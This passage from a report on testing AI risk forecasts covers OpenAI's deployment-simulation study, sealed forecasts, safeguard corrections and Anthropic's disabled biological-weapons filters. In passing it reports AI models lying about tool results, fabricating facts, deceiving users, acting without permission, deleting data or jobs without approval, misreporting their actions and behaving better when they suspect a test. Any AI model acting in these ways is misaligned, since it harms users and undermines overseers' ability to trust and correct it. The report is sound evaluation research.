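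In the inflation example, readers also can't work out the unconditional forecast from the conditional one alone. Suppose everyone knows that the staff forecast 4% inflation if the interest rate stays at 3%, and that each extra point on the rate lowers inflation by half a point. The unconditional forecast is 3.5% if the staff expect a rate of 4%, but 3% if they expect a rate of 5%. Readers could use a second conditional forecast to estimate the effect of interest rates, but they still wouldn't know which rate to expect. Likewise, if a developer forecasts a 20% risk from releasing a model, readers can't tell from that forecast whether the developer plans to release it.

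Faust and Leeper also doubted that the Bank of England's published forecasts were truly conditional. The bank's inflation forecasts assumed that interest rates would stay the same, and they usually showed inflation returning to target within about two years. If those forecasts had been right, the bank would seldom have needed to change rates, yet it changed them often and fairly predictably. The bank also published a second set of forecasts that used the path of interest rates the market expected. When Faust and Leeper compared the two sets, the implied effect of interest rates varied widely in size and sometimes changed sign.

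An AI risk estimate could have the same flaw. A forecaster who is asked to estimate the risk under standard safeguards may lower the estimate slightly because they expect extra safeguards. If an evaluator then adjusted the forecast for those extra safeguards, their effect would be counted twice.

Faust and Leeper recommend that central banks first publish an unconditional forecast of interest rates, then unconditional forecasts of inflation and growth, and only then conditional forecasts. They acknowledge the likely objection that people might treat the interest rate forecast as a promise, making it harder for the bank to change course.

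### Does the assumed decision matter in practice?

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld concluded that the usual objection to testing conditional forecasts by standard methods is correct in theory but of minor practical importance for central banks. The Bank of England and Brazil's central bank both published two sets of forecasts, one assuming that interest rates would stay constant and the other that they would follow the market's expectations. In theory, the constant-rate forecasts should be less accurate than the market-rate ones, and forecasts that use the bank's own expected path should be the most accurate. Neither bank published its own path, so the researchers estimated one for the Bank of England from how market rates moved after its announcements. They found hardly any significant differences in accuracy between the forecasts.

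This result is less reassuring than it may seem. The Bank of England data cover only 11 years, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. If the bank's two sets of forecasts did not reflect a consistent view of how interest rates work, as Faust and Leeper's results suggest, economists could learn little about the assumption's effect from comparing their accuracy. The two assumed paths also differed fairly modestly, whereas the decision to release or withhold an AI model can mean the difference between a 40% risk and none.

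Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, avoid the problem by replacing the assumed interest rates with the ones the committee actually set. They study statistical models that predict several economic variables from their recent values. They put the actual rates into the model and calculate what it would have predicted for growth and inflation. The assumed path is then correct, so any systematic errors must come from the model.

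The method tests the forecasting model rather than the forecasts people used at the time, and it requires a model that someone can rerun. An AI developer with a numerical risk model could enter the safeguards it eventually used and recalculate the risk. But if the developer withheld the AI system, the recalculated risk from release would be zero whether the original estimate was good or bad.

Clark and McCracken's simulations also show that the tests can be unreliable with a realistic amount of data. With 100 forecasts from a correct model, a standard efficiency test should wrongly reject the forecasts about 10% of the time, but it did so 23% of the time for forecasts one quarter ahead and 36% for four quarters ahead. A resampling method brought most error rates close to 10%. When the researchers changed the relationships in the simulated economy, Faust and Wright's regression detected the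 resulting fault in only 7% of cases for forecasts two quarters ahead, while a simple bias test detected it in 75%.

*Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019) tests whether forecasters who change their interest-rate assumption also adjust their other forecasts to match. It finds no strong evidence of systematic bias in these adjustments, either in the Greenbook or in two surveys of private forecasters. A similar test could show whether a developer adjusts its risk estimates sensibly when its planned safeguards change, although consistent estimates could still all be too low.

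### How much carries over to AI releases?

Errors in AI forecasts can also be split into ordinary error and the effect of a changed decision. To separate the two, an evaluator needs a record of which safeguards the forecaster assumed, which the forecaster expected, and which the developer used. Economists can get an independent estimate of the expected interest rate from futures markets, but an evaluator of AI forecasts would probably have to ask the forecasters, before the decision, how likely they thought each option was.

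Estimating β would be much harder. A central bank moves a single interest rate up and down in small steps, and Faust and Wright's method relies on those steps being modest and their effects being proportional. Safeguards come in many kinds, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who can use a model, and a filter that works on one model may fail on the next. Developers can also withhold a model, which is a large step.

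Economists can also limit the feedback by testing short-term forecasts. Interest rates take a while to affect inflation, so a forecast for the current quarter is nearly the same whether it is conditional or unconditional. Shortening the forecast period doesn't remove the feedback for AI developers, because withholding a model immediately changes the risk to outside users.

Economists also have far more data. Rossi and Sekhposyan's record covers about 160 quarters, and Faust and Wright found 22 forecasts too few to learn much about the Bank of England. A developer that released a new model every month would take nearly two years to make 22 forecasts and more than 13 years to make 160, by which time its newest models would have little in common with its first. A withheld model also has no record of public use, whereas inflation has a value every quarter whatever the committee decides.

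These methods therefore work best where a developer releases its models, counts the same behaviour each time and changes its safeguards only slightly. Forecasts of misbehaviour rates come closest to meeting these conditions.

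## What happened when OpenAI checked its forecasts of model misbehaviour?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave with the rates they measured after release. The forecasts distinguished common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones. But for GPT-5.4, the only model whose outcomes the researchers hadn't seen when they fixed their forecasts, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates wouldn't change.

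### How OpenAI makes the forecasts

In a method called deployment simulation, the researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new candidate model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. If 12 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.

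The researchers then freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers grade its real replies in the same way and compare the resulting rate with the forecast rate. A grader that misses a third of all harassment should miss about a third in both sets of replies, so its mistakes largely cancel out in the comparison. The outcome is therefore the rate the graders report, which may not be the true rate.

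The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, employees and conversations with attached files.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the forecasts too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all of the conversations from traditional evaluations. The simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, including rare catastrophic failures.

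### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers compared 60 forecasts with outcomes, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

Across the 20 behaviours, the correlation between the GPT-5.4 forecasts and the outcomes is 0.88. GPT-5.2's actual rates correlate with the same outcomes almost as well, at 0.87. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others and tend to remain so from one model to the next.

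The individual forecasts ranged from excellent to very poor. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
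| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The actual rate was about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

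The simulation was better than OpenAI's older evaluations at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. The older evaluations use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the older evaluations in 7 (54%). Three of the older evaluations' six misses involved extremism, which they did not detect in any of the models. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older evaluations in 16.

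A test restricted to behaviours whose rates changed a lot can make the forecasts look better than they are, because a prediction of no change is then certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but for only 3 of the other 9.

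The main preregistered test covered all 20 behaviours. It scored the simulation and the old rates by how probable each made the observed counts, then calculated how often chance alone would favour the simulation as strongly. The p-value was 0.66, which is no evidence that the simulation was better. The simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 behaviours but much worse on fabricated facts. Without that behaviour, its total score would have been better.

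### Three versions of the result

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, then replaced them on April 20 with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21. While analysing them, they found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. They had also miscalculated the estimates from the older evaluations. Each version gave different p-values:

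| Version | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against older evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April 20 forecasts, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final comparison with the older evaluations has a p-value just below the conventional 0.05 threshold. Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

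### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast made this way can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, the researchers ran another simulation after release, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. They could then split the error in two:

actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ new simulation) × (new simulation ÷ forecast)

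The first ratio measures the simulation's realism, since both rates come from the same model and the same kind of conversation. The second measures the effect of the change in conversations. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the new simulation gives 20 and the actual rate is 15. The change in conversations doubled the simulated rate, but the simulation overstated the new rate by a third. The two errors partly cancel, so the actual rate is 1.5 times the forecast.

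The simulation's lack of realism caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the simulation was unrealistic mainly because they generated its replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

This split of the errors has no term for the policy decision, unlike Faust and Wright's split of central bank errors. If OpenAI had added a safeguard after release that made GPT-5.4 misbehave less, the effect would look like a lack of realism in the simulation.

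### Do the GPT-5.4 forecasts pass the standard tests?

The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 averaged 61 per 100,000 and the outcomes averaged 72. Twelve forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was right to the nearest tenth. A Mincer-Zarnowitz regression on the published figures gives a slope of 0.89 and an intercept of 18 per 100,000. A simple joint test doesn't reject the ideal slope of 1 and intercept of 0.

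Running the regression on logarithms gives a slope of 0.80, and the joint test now rejects the ideal values at the 5% level. The first regression depends mostly on a few very common behaviours, while the second gives a threefold error the same weight whether the behaviour is common or rare. Neither result is strong evidence, because the test treats the 20 errors as independent when they all come from one model and one simulation.

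The forecasters may also have left some information unused. Their simulation of GPT-5.2 on its own conversations gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. That was a reason to expect the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 to be too low as well. Scaling it up in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. But the same adjustment would have improved only four of the nine disallowed-content forecasts for which the paper gives the necessary figures, so the bias was only partly predictable.

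### Which of these problems involve feedback?

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after OpenAI had released those models, so the forecasts couldn't have affected the releases. The same is true of the April 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in early March. The late update weakens the study as a test of forecasting before release, but it also rules out feedback through the release decision.

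It is less clear whether the March 6 forecasts came before the model's release. Williams and colleagues say they did, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, is dated March 5. Either way, the researchers couldn't have seen the outcomes when they registered the forecasts, because the outcomes came from replies between March 12 and March 26.

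The study included only models that OpenAI chose to release, and forecasts can affect that choice. OpenAI reported in June that deployment simulation had already influenced its safeguards and deployment decisions. If a high forecast leads OpenAI to withhold a model, the forecast can't be checked against the model's behaviour in deployment.

This selection could make the remaining forecasts look too low. Suppose two candidate models would each misbehave 20 times per 100,000 replies, but simulation errors produce forecasts of 10 and 30. If OpenAI releases only the model with the forecast of 10, the actual rate will be twice the forecast. The accurate forecaster in the example of 100 models avoided this problem by reporting every risk correctly, but simulated rates always contain some error.

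OpenAI does sometimes withhold models for misbehaviour. On September 28, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*. In internal tests, the model had acted deceptively, taken actions without users' permission and failed to report accurately what it had done.

A change to a model's system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI adds to each conversation, involves feedback only if OpenAI made it in response to a forecast. For example, OpenAI might rewrite the instructions because a forecast predicted harassment, and harassment might fall as a result. If OpenAI was only trying to make replies shorter and harassment happened to fall, the difference between forecast and outcome would be ordinary forecast error. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need a dated record of each change and the reason for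 it.

Such changes could matter a lot. In the earlier deployments, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that updates to system prompts and other adjustments may have contributed to this weekly variation.

Most of the remaining errors would have arisen even if OpenAI had ignored its forecasts, because users bring new kinds of requests to a more capable model and unrealistic software distorts a simulation. Extra safeguards are also a poor explanation for forecasts that were mostly too low, since effective safeguards make misbehaviour rarer than forecast.

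### What became of the later forecasts?

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, but it has had trouble checking them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the method as experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The forecasts covered the model alone, and OpenAI expected the real rates of disallowed content to be lower than forecast because other safeguards would block some replies.

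In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much. Such changes can greatly alter a forecast. In the April card, OpenAI forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, and in the July card it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the sixfold drop seems to come from the change in method. To check a forecast later, a developer has to keep a working copy of the original graders and settings.

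OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority for future cards. Meanwhile, it tested the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour. This test measures how realistic the simulation is, but not whether OpenAI can predict how a model will behave before anyone has used it.

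The July card includes one rough comparison with real use. In simulations of OpenAI employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model. Part of the work replayed in the simulations came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier. OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged the absolute rates to be low, and it advised people to supervise the model's coding work.

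OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, forecast that GPT-6 Astra would misbehave less than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's sections on model safety and alignment do not compare the July forecasts for ChatGPT with what happened.

Two things would complicate a check of the Astra forecast. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original tasks, which several models had done. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast is too low. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work that involves tools, inside and outside the company. Inside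 the company, the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a task, so a low rate of serious misbehaviour could partly reflect their interventions.

Outsiders can make similar forecasts without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more 64% of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI reported a best-fit slope of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.65 between these forecasts and real rates. An outside forecaster could record predictions before release without showing them to OpenAI, but would still depend on the company for the outcomes.

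## Which tests stay valid when decisions are left as they are?

If OpenAI never sees an outside forecaster's predictions, they can't influence what it releases. Hiding forecasts from the people who decide is one way to make the standard tests valid again without changing how a developer decides. An evaluator can also choose outcomes that the decision doesn't affect, collect forecasts only once the decision is final, or adjust the outcomes afterwards.

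### Forecasts of test results

Once a model is trained, its score on a test doesn't depend on whether the developer later releases it. A forecaster might give a 70% chance that the model will solve more than half the problems in next week's hacking test. If it solves fewer, the reason can't be that the developer heeded a warning.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran in July 2026. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. A forecaster could have predicted that count beforehand, so it is suitable for testing forecasts.

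The developer must run the test whatever the forecast is. If it skips the test when the forecast is reassuring, the record will contain only the worrying cases. It must also test the same model that the forecast was about, so a developer that responds to a high forecast with more safety training has to test the earlier version too. And the testers shouldn't know the forecast, because they may spend longer on a model they expect to succeed.

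The main limitation is that a forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still misjudge the risk of release, because scores are an uncertain guide to harm. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic found it hard to judge from strong biology scores how much a model would help a real attacker over several months. Attackers' skills are uncertain, experts disagree about how much hands-on know-how matters, and researchers have to test models on substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

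### Sealed forecasts

A forecast is sealed if the forecaster records it in advance and nobody who makes or influences the decision can see it. Keeping a forecast secret from the public doesn't seal it if the decision-makers can still read it. For example, the Federal Reserve keeps its staff's forecasts secret from the public, but not from the committee that sets interest rates. Registering a forecast in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, doesn't seal it either, because this stops the forecaster from changing the number but doesn't stop the decision-makers from reading it.

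The proof that sealing works is short. Let y be the outcome after whatever decision the developer makes, and I be what the forecaster knows. The expected squared error of a forecast f is again Var(y | I) + (E[y | I] − f)².

Sealing the forecast f prevents it from influencing the release decision and, through that decision, the mean E[y | I] and variance Var(y | I). The best forecast is therefore the conditional mean again, so its error averages zero and nothing in I predicts the error. The bias, Mincer-Zarnowitz, efficiency and calibration tests all apply. The forecaster also can't improve a Brier score by exaggerating, because a sealed forecast can't make an incident less likely.

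The developer's decision can still be hard to predict, but in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model this no longer biases the forecast. In the earlier case, an AI model would cause 30 minor incidents a month and the target is 20. Suppose that, without the forecast, the developer expects 24 incidents, which is 4 above the target, and tries to prevent 4x of them, where x averages 0.5 and has a variance of 0.1. The best sealed forecast is 30 − 2, or 28. The uncertainty about x adds 0.1 × 4², or 1.6, to the expected squared error of every forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by moving the forecast towards the target.

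These tests check forecasts of the risk after the developer's decision, not the risk if the developer releases the model. In the example of 100 models, a forecaster might know which models the developer would withhold, but not whether releasing them would carry a 40% risk or a 1% risk. That forecaster would write 0% for those models and pass, as would a forecaster who knew every risk.

The developer still needs advice, but it should come from someone other than the sealed forecaster. A person in both roles could openly warn of a 40% risk, see the developer withhold the model, and get a perfect score for a sealed forecast of 0%.

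Sealing forecasts could also keep a developer from hearing about a danger that only the forecaster has noticed. An emergency rule could let the forecaster break the seal, but the evaluator would have to drop the revealed forecasts from the test. The remaining forecasts would still be testable, because the forecaster chose which ones to reveal using only what they knew at the time. But the test would no longer cover the most serious warnings.

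Even when forecasts are sealed, a forecaster can pass without knowing much. Someone who wrote 2.8% for all 100 models would be unbiased and perfectly calibrated. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) points out that a test can reject an optimal but uninformed forecast only if the evaluator has a suitable variable to test it against. The adviser's open estimates would be suitable here if the sealed forecaster had seen them, because the incident rate is 5% for models with an open estimate of 10% and lower for the rest.

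### Forecasting again after the decision

Testers can also ask for a new forecast once the developer has settled the release decision and the safeguards. The forecaster then knows what the developer plans to do, and the forecast comes too late to change that plan. A forecast conditional on the decision and safeguards is now the same as an unconditional one.

In the 100-model example, the accurate forecaster would report 2% for the 40 models released with standard safeguards and 5% for the 40 with extra safeguards, and both figures would match the outcomes. The poor forecaster would also report 5% for models with extra safeguards, believing that the safeguards had halved a 10% risk. But the poor forecaster's record includes 60 such models, which should cause six incidents instead of the three forecast. Given enough models, the poor forecaster would now fail, despite having passed the original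 tests.

The forecaster can also use the release decision to make the new forecast. Suppose a well-informed release committee withholds the riskier half of the models reported at 10%, and the remaining models have a 4% risk. A forecaster who sees which models the committee released can lower the forecast for those models to 4%.

The evaluator then has to check that nobody responds to the new forecast. Safeguards change after release. Anthropic's February report describes repeated changes to its classifiers, the AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers, to make them harder to evade and to cut costs. If the forecast is meant to allow for such changes, they are an ordinary source of error. But if a manager reads a forecast of 5% and orders closer monitoring of that model, the forecast has again affected the outcome it predicts. Sealing the new forecast would prevent this. Otherwise,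 the evaluator needs a dated list of later changes and the reasons for them.

Stopping the incident count when safeguards change can create a bias of its own. If a developer tightens safeguards at the first sign of trouble, the count will often end just before the incidents the forecaster predicted.

This design can't test an estimate of the risk of releasing a model that the developer withheld. It also tests a different estimate from the one that informed the decision. A forecaster under pressure to approve a launch might understate the risk beforehand, then report it honestly once the estimate can no longer affect the decision.

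### Revision tests when plans change

Revision tests check whether successive forecasts of the same event move predictably. They stay valid for sealed unconditional forecasts, because a forecast that nobody reads can't change the risk before the next one is made. News about the developer's plans then counts like any other news. Suppose a model has a 10% risk with standard safeguards and a 5% risk with extra ones, and on Monday the developer is equally likely to choose either. Monday's sealed forecast is 7.5%. On Thursday the forecaster learns of the choice and revises the forecast to 10% or 5%, so the average revision is zero.

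Conditional forecasts can fail this test when the assumed plan changes. For example, the forecast might be 10% on Monday, when the plan is to use standard safeguards, and 5% on Thursday, when the plan includes extra safeguards. The forecasts differ because they assume different plans, not because the forecaster ignored news about the model. If plans usually become stricter as a release approaches, most revisions would be downwards and the test would reject an accurate forecaster.

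The solution is for every forecast to assume the same plan, such as release with standard safeguards. Then only news about the model and its likely users should change the risk estimate. The revision test doesn't require outcomes, so an evaluator can apply it even to models the developer eventually withholds, but it still can't show that the estimates are too low.

If forecasters update often, testing each week's forecasts separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance of rejecting at least one set of good forecasts. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023) gives a way to test several forecast horizons together. The method applies to quantile forecasts, such as a number of incidents that the forecaster is 90% sure the model won't exceed.

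### Correcting outcomes for safeguards

If an evaluator knows how well a safeguard works, they can estimate what would have happened without it. For a safeguard that prevents a share s of incidents,

risk without the safeguard = observed rate ÷ (1 − s)

The extra safeguards in the 100-model example prevent half of all incidents, so the evaluator doubles the incident rate observed among released models. This raises the accurate forecaster's rate from 5% to 10%, matching the reported risk. The poor forecaster's rate rises from 10% to 20%, which is twice the reported risk.

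The evaluator may not need an exact value of s. If they know only that the safeguards prevent between 30% and 70% of incidents, the corrected rate is 7–17% for the accurate forecaster and 14–33% for the poor one. Only the first range includes the reported 10%.

The correction becomes unreliable when safeguards are very effective. If safeguards prevent 99% of incidents, each observed incident counts as 100, and a record with no incidents gives an estimate of zero whatever the underlying risk was. For a withheld model, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate.

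The value of s has to come from a source other than the incident count, such as a company's own logs. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. A second model scores each action for risk, and a "gate" blocks actions that score too high. If the logs come from a period when the gate let everything through, a researcher can find the point at which a stricter gate would have stopped the agent. It is harder to use logs from a strict gate to work out what would happen under a looser one, because they don't show what the agent would have done if the gate had let it continue. An evaluator faces this harder problem when using outcomes recorded with extra safeguards to estimate the risk without them.

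One remedy is to save a copy of the test environment where two rules would lead to different actions, and rerun the agent from there. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try something else. Logs of 7,200 runs without a gate weren't enough to determine whether either gate was acceptable, because they contained no refusals. Rerunning only the runs that each gate would have interrupted led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

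The logs must also record when harm occurred. If they show only that a run was harmful, nobody can tell whether the gate would have intervened before or after the harm. Leaving out the timing raised the researchers' upper limit on a gate's harm by as much as 2.5 times.

Medical researchers check how sensitive such corrections are by deliberately using the wrong treatment effect. In one table in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), the average gap between predicted and observed risk for men taking statins was 2.3 percentage points. It rose to 2.6 points when the researchers multiplied the assumed effect of statins by 0.8, and fell to 2.1 points when they multiplied it by 1.2. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. But a wrong assumption can make the calibration look slightly better, so good calibration after a correction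 doesn't prove the correction was right.

Another method doesn't require a value for s. If a developer adds safeguards to only some of the models with the same reported risk, the evaluator can test the others and give them more weight. Pajouheshnia and colleagues weight each untreated patient by 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance that such a patient would receive treatment. If 60% of the models with a reported risk of 10% had extra safeguards, each of the rest would count 2.5 times.

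In their simulations, this worked when treatment was random or moderately related to risk and the researchers had recorded everything relevant. It gave wrong answers when an unrecorded factor strongly affected both treatment and outcome, or when some groups of patients always received treatment. A release rule with a cut-off creates the second problem. In the 100-model example, every model reported at 10% has extra safeguards, so there are no models at that risk level without them to weight.

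### Worst-case bounds for outcomes nobody sees

When the evaluator knows nothing about the missing outcomes, they can still calculate the lowest and highest averages that are possible. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, apply it to outcomes between 0 and 1:

lowest average = observed average × share observed

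highest average = lowest average + share missing

The lowest figure comes from counting every missing outcome as 0, and the highest from counting every one as 1. The width of this range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, however large the sample is.

Suppose the evaluator wants the average risk of the 100 models if the developer had released them all with standard safeguards. Only 40 models provide that outcome directly, and they should cause 0.8 incidents. If each of the other 60 would have caused no incident, the average is 0.8%, and if each would have caused one, it is 60.8%. The evaluator can narrow the range by making assumptions:

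| Assumption | Accurate forecaster's record | Poor forecaster's record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 60.8% | 0.8% to 60.8% |
| Extra safeguards never cause incidents | 2.8% to 60.8% | 6.8% to 60.8% |
| Extra safeguards halve the risk | 4.8% to 24.8% | 12.8% |
| *Average forecast, for comparison* | *12.8%* | *6.8%* |

Under the second assumption, a model that caused an incident despite extra safeguards would also have caused one without them. The bounds still reject neither forecaster, although the poor one's average is right at the edge. The third assumption leaves a 20-point range for the accurate forecaster, because the 20 withheld models have no outcome after release. The poor forecaster's record has no withheld models, so the range is a single figure, and the forecast fails.

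Pollsters face an extreme version of this problem. In May 2024, 54.4% of respondents to US polls supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters report a figure near 54% by assuming that, after adjusting for traits such as age, people who didn't respond have the same views as those who did.

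The equivalent assumption for AI would be that withheld models are as risky as released models with the same reported risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this kind of assumption in settings such as court decisions, where a judge may know facts about a case that are missing from the data. The paper obtains exact answers only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, selection is unrelated to the missing outcomes, and that every type of case has some chance of selection. A developer that withholds every model above a cut-off for reported risk violates the second assumption.

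Dominitz and Manski prefer weaker assumptions that limit how far the missing outcomes can differ from the observed ones. Suppose an evaluator concludes from tests in a secure environment that the 20 withheld models would have had an average risk between 20% and 50%. If the extra safeguards are known to halve risk, the range for all 100 models narrows to 8.8–14.8%. The accurate forecaster's average forecast of 12.8% would pass, and an average forecast of 6.8% would fail. But this result depends on how well the secure tests represent real use, so the evaluator should show how the conclusion changes if they represent it poorly.

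### Did the assumed safeguards run?

All these designs require recording the conditions the forecaster assumed and checking that those conditions held. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters show how a large error can go unnoticed.

Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. The two main groups it listed with access to unfiltered models were a life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and government users with security clearances. Other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users". Anthropic expected filter failures that let harmful questions through to be rare.

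The filters were in fact off for a much larger group. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening too weak to stop the kind of attacker Anthropic was worried about. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked.

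Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main worry was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

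That change is a true revision, since both ratings describe the risk in February. Whether the original rating was a forecasting error depends on what it was meant to cover. If it was a forecast of the risk with working filters, the outcome can't test it, because that condition wasn't met. If it covered everything Anthropic was doing, which is how the February report describes its scope, then overlooking the gap was a forecasting error.

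An undetected gap of this kind would also make a safeguard correction inaccurate. Suppose that the extra safeguards in the 100-model example fail, unnoticed, on half of the accurate forecaster's 40 safeguarded models. The incident rate is then 7.5% instead of 5%. An evaluator who doubles this rate to correct for the safeguards gets 15% and concludes that a correct forecast of 10% was too low.

Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the filters blocked the same things on each. But test prompts reveal a faulty flag only if they are sent through the route that the flag affects. An evaluator should test every route, including those used by contractors and staff, with prompts that the filters ought to block. They should also record how many exchanges the filters examined, because finding no dangerous requests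 is uninformative if the filters weren't running.

Records of outcomes can have similar gaps. The August report describes an AI agent that deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive system at Anthropic. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring the agent. Elsewhere, the company checked only 0.2% of some internal traffic. At that rate, the monitor would have about a 2% chance of examining at least one of ten separate incidents, so a count based on it would usually be zero.

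Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company assumes. Forecasters could estimate the reliability of such controls too, for instance by giving the probability that the filters will cover at least 99.9% of traffic over the next three months. An auditor could check that forecast even if no one tried to misuse the models.

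## What would random variation in release decisions add?

An evaluator needs to know how well a safeguard works to correct an incident count for its effect. The evaluator can't learn this from the count if every model with the same reported risk gets the same treatment. A developer can solve this problem by randomizing a small part of the decision, so that models with the same reported risk sometimes get different treatments.

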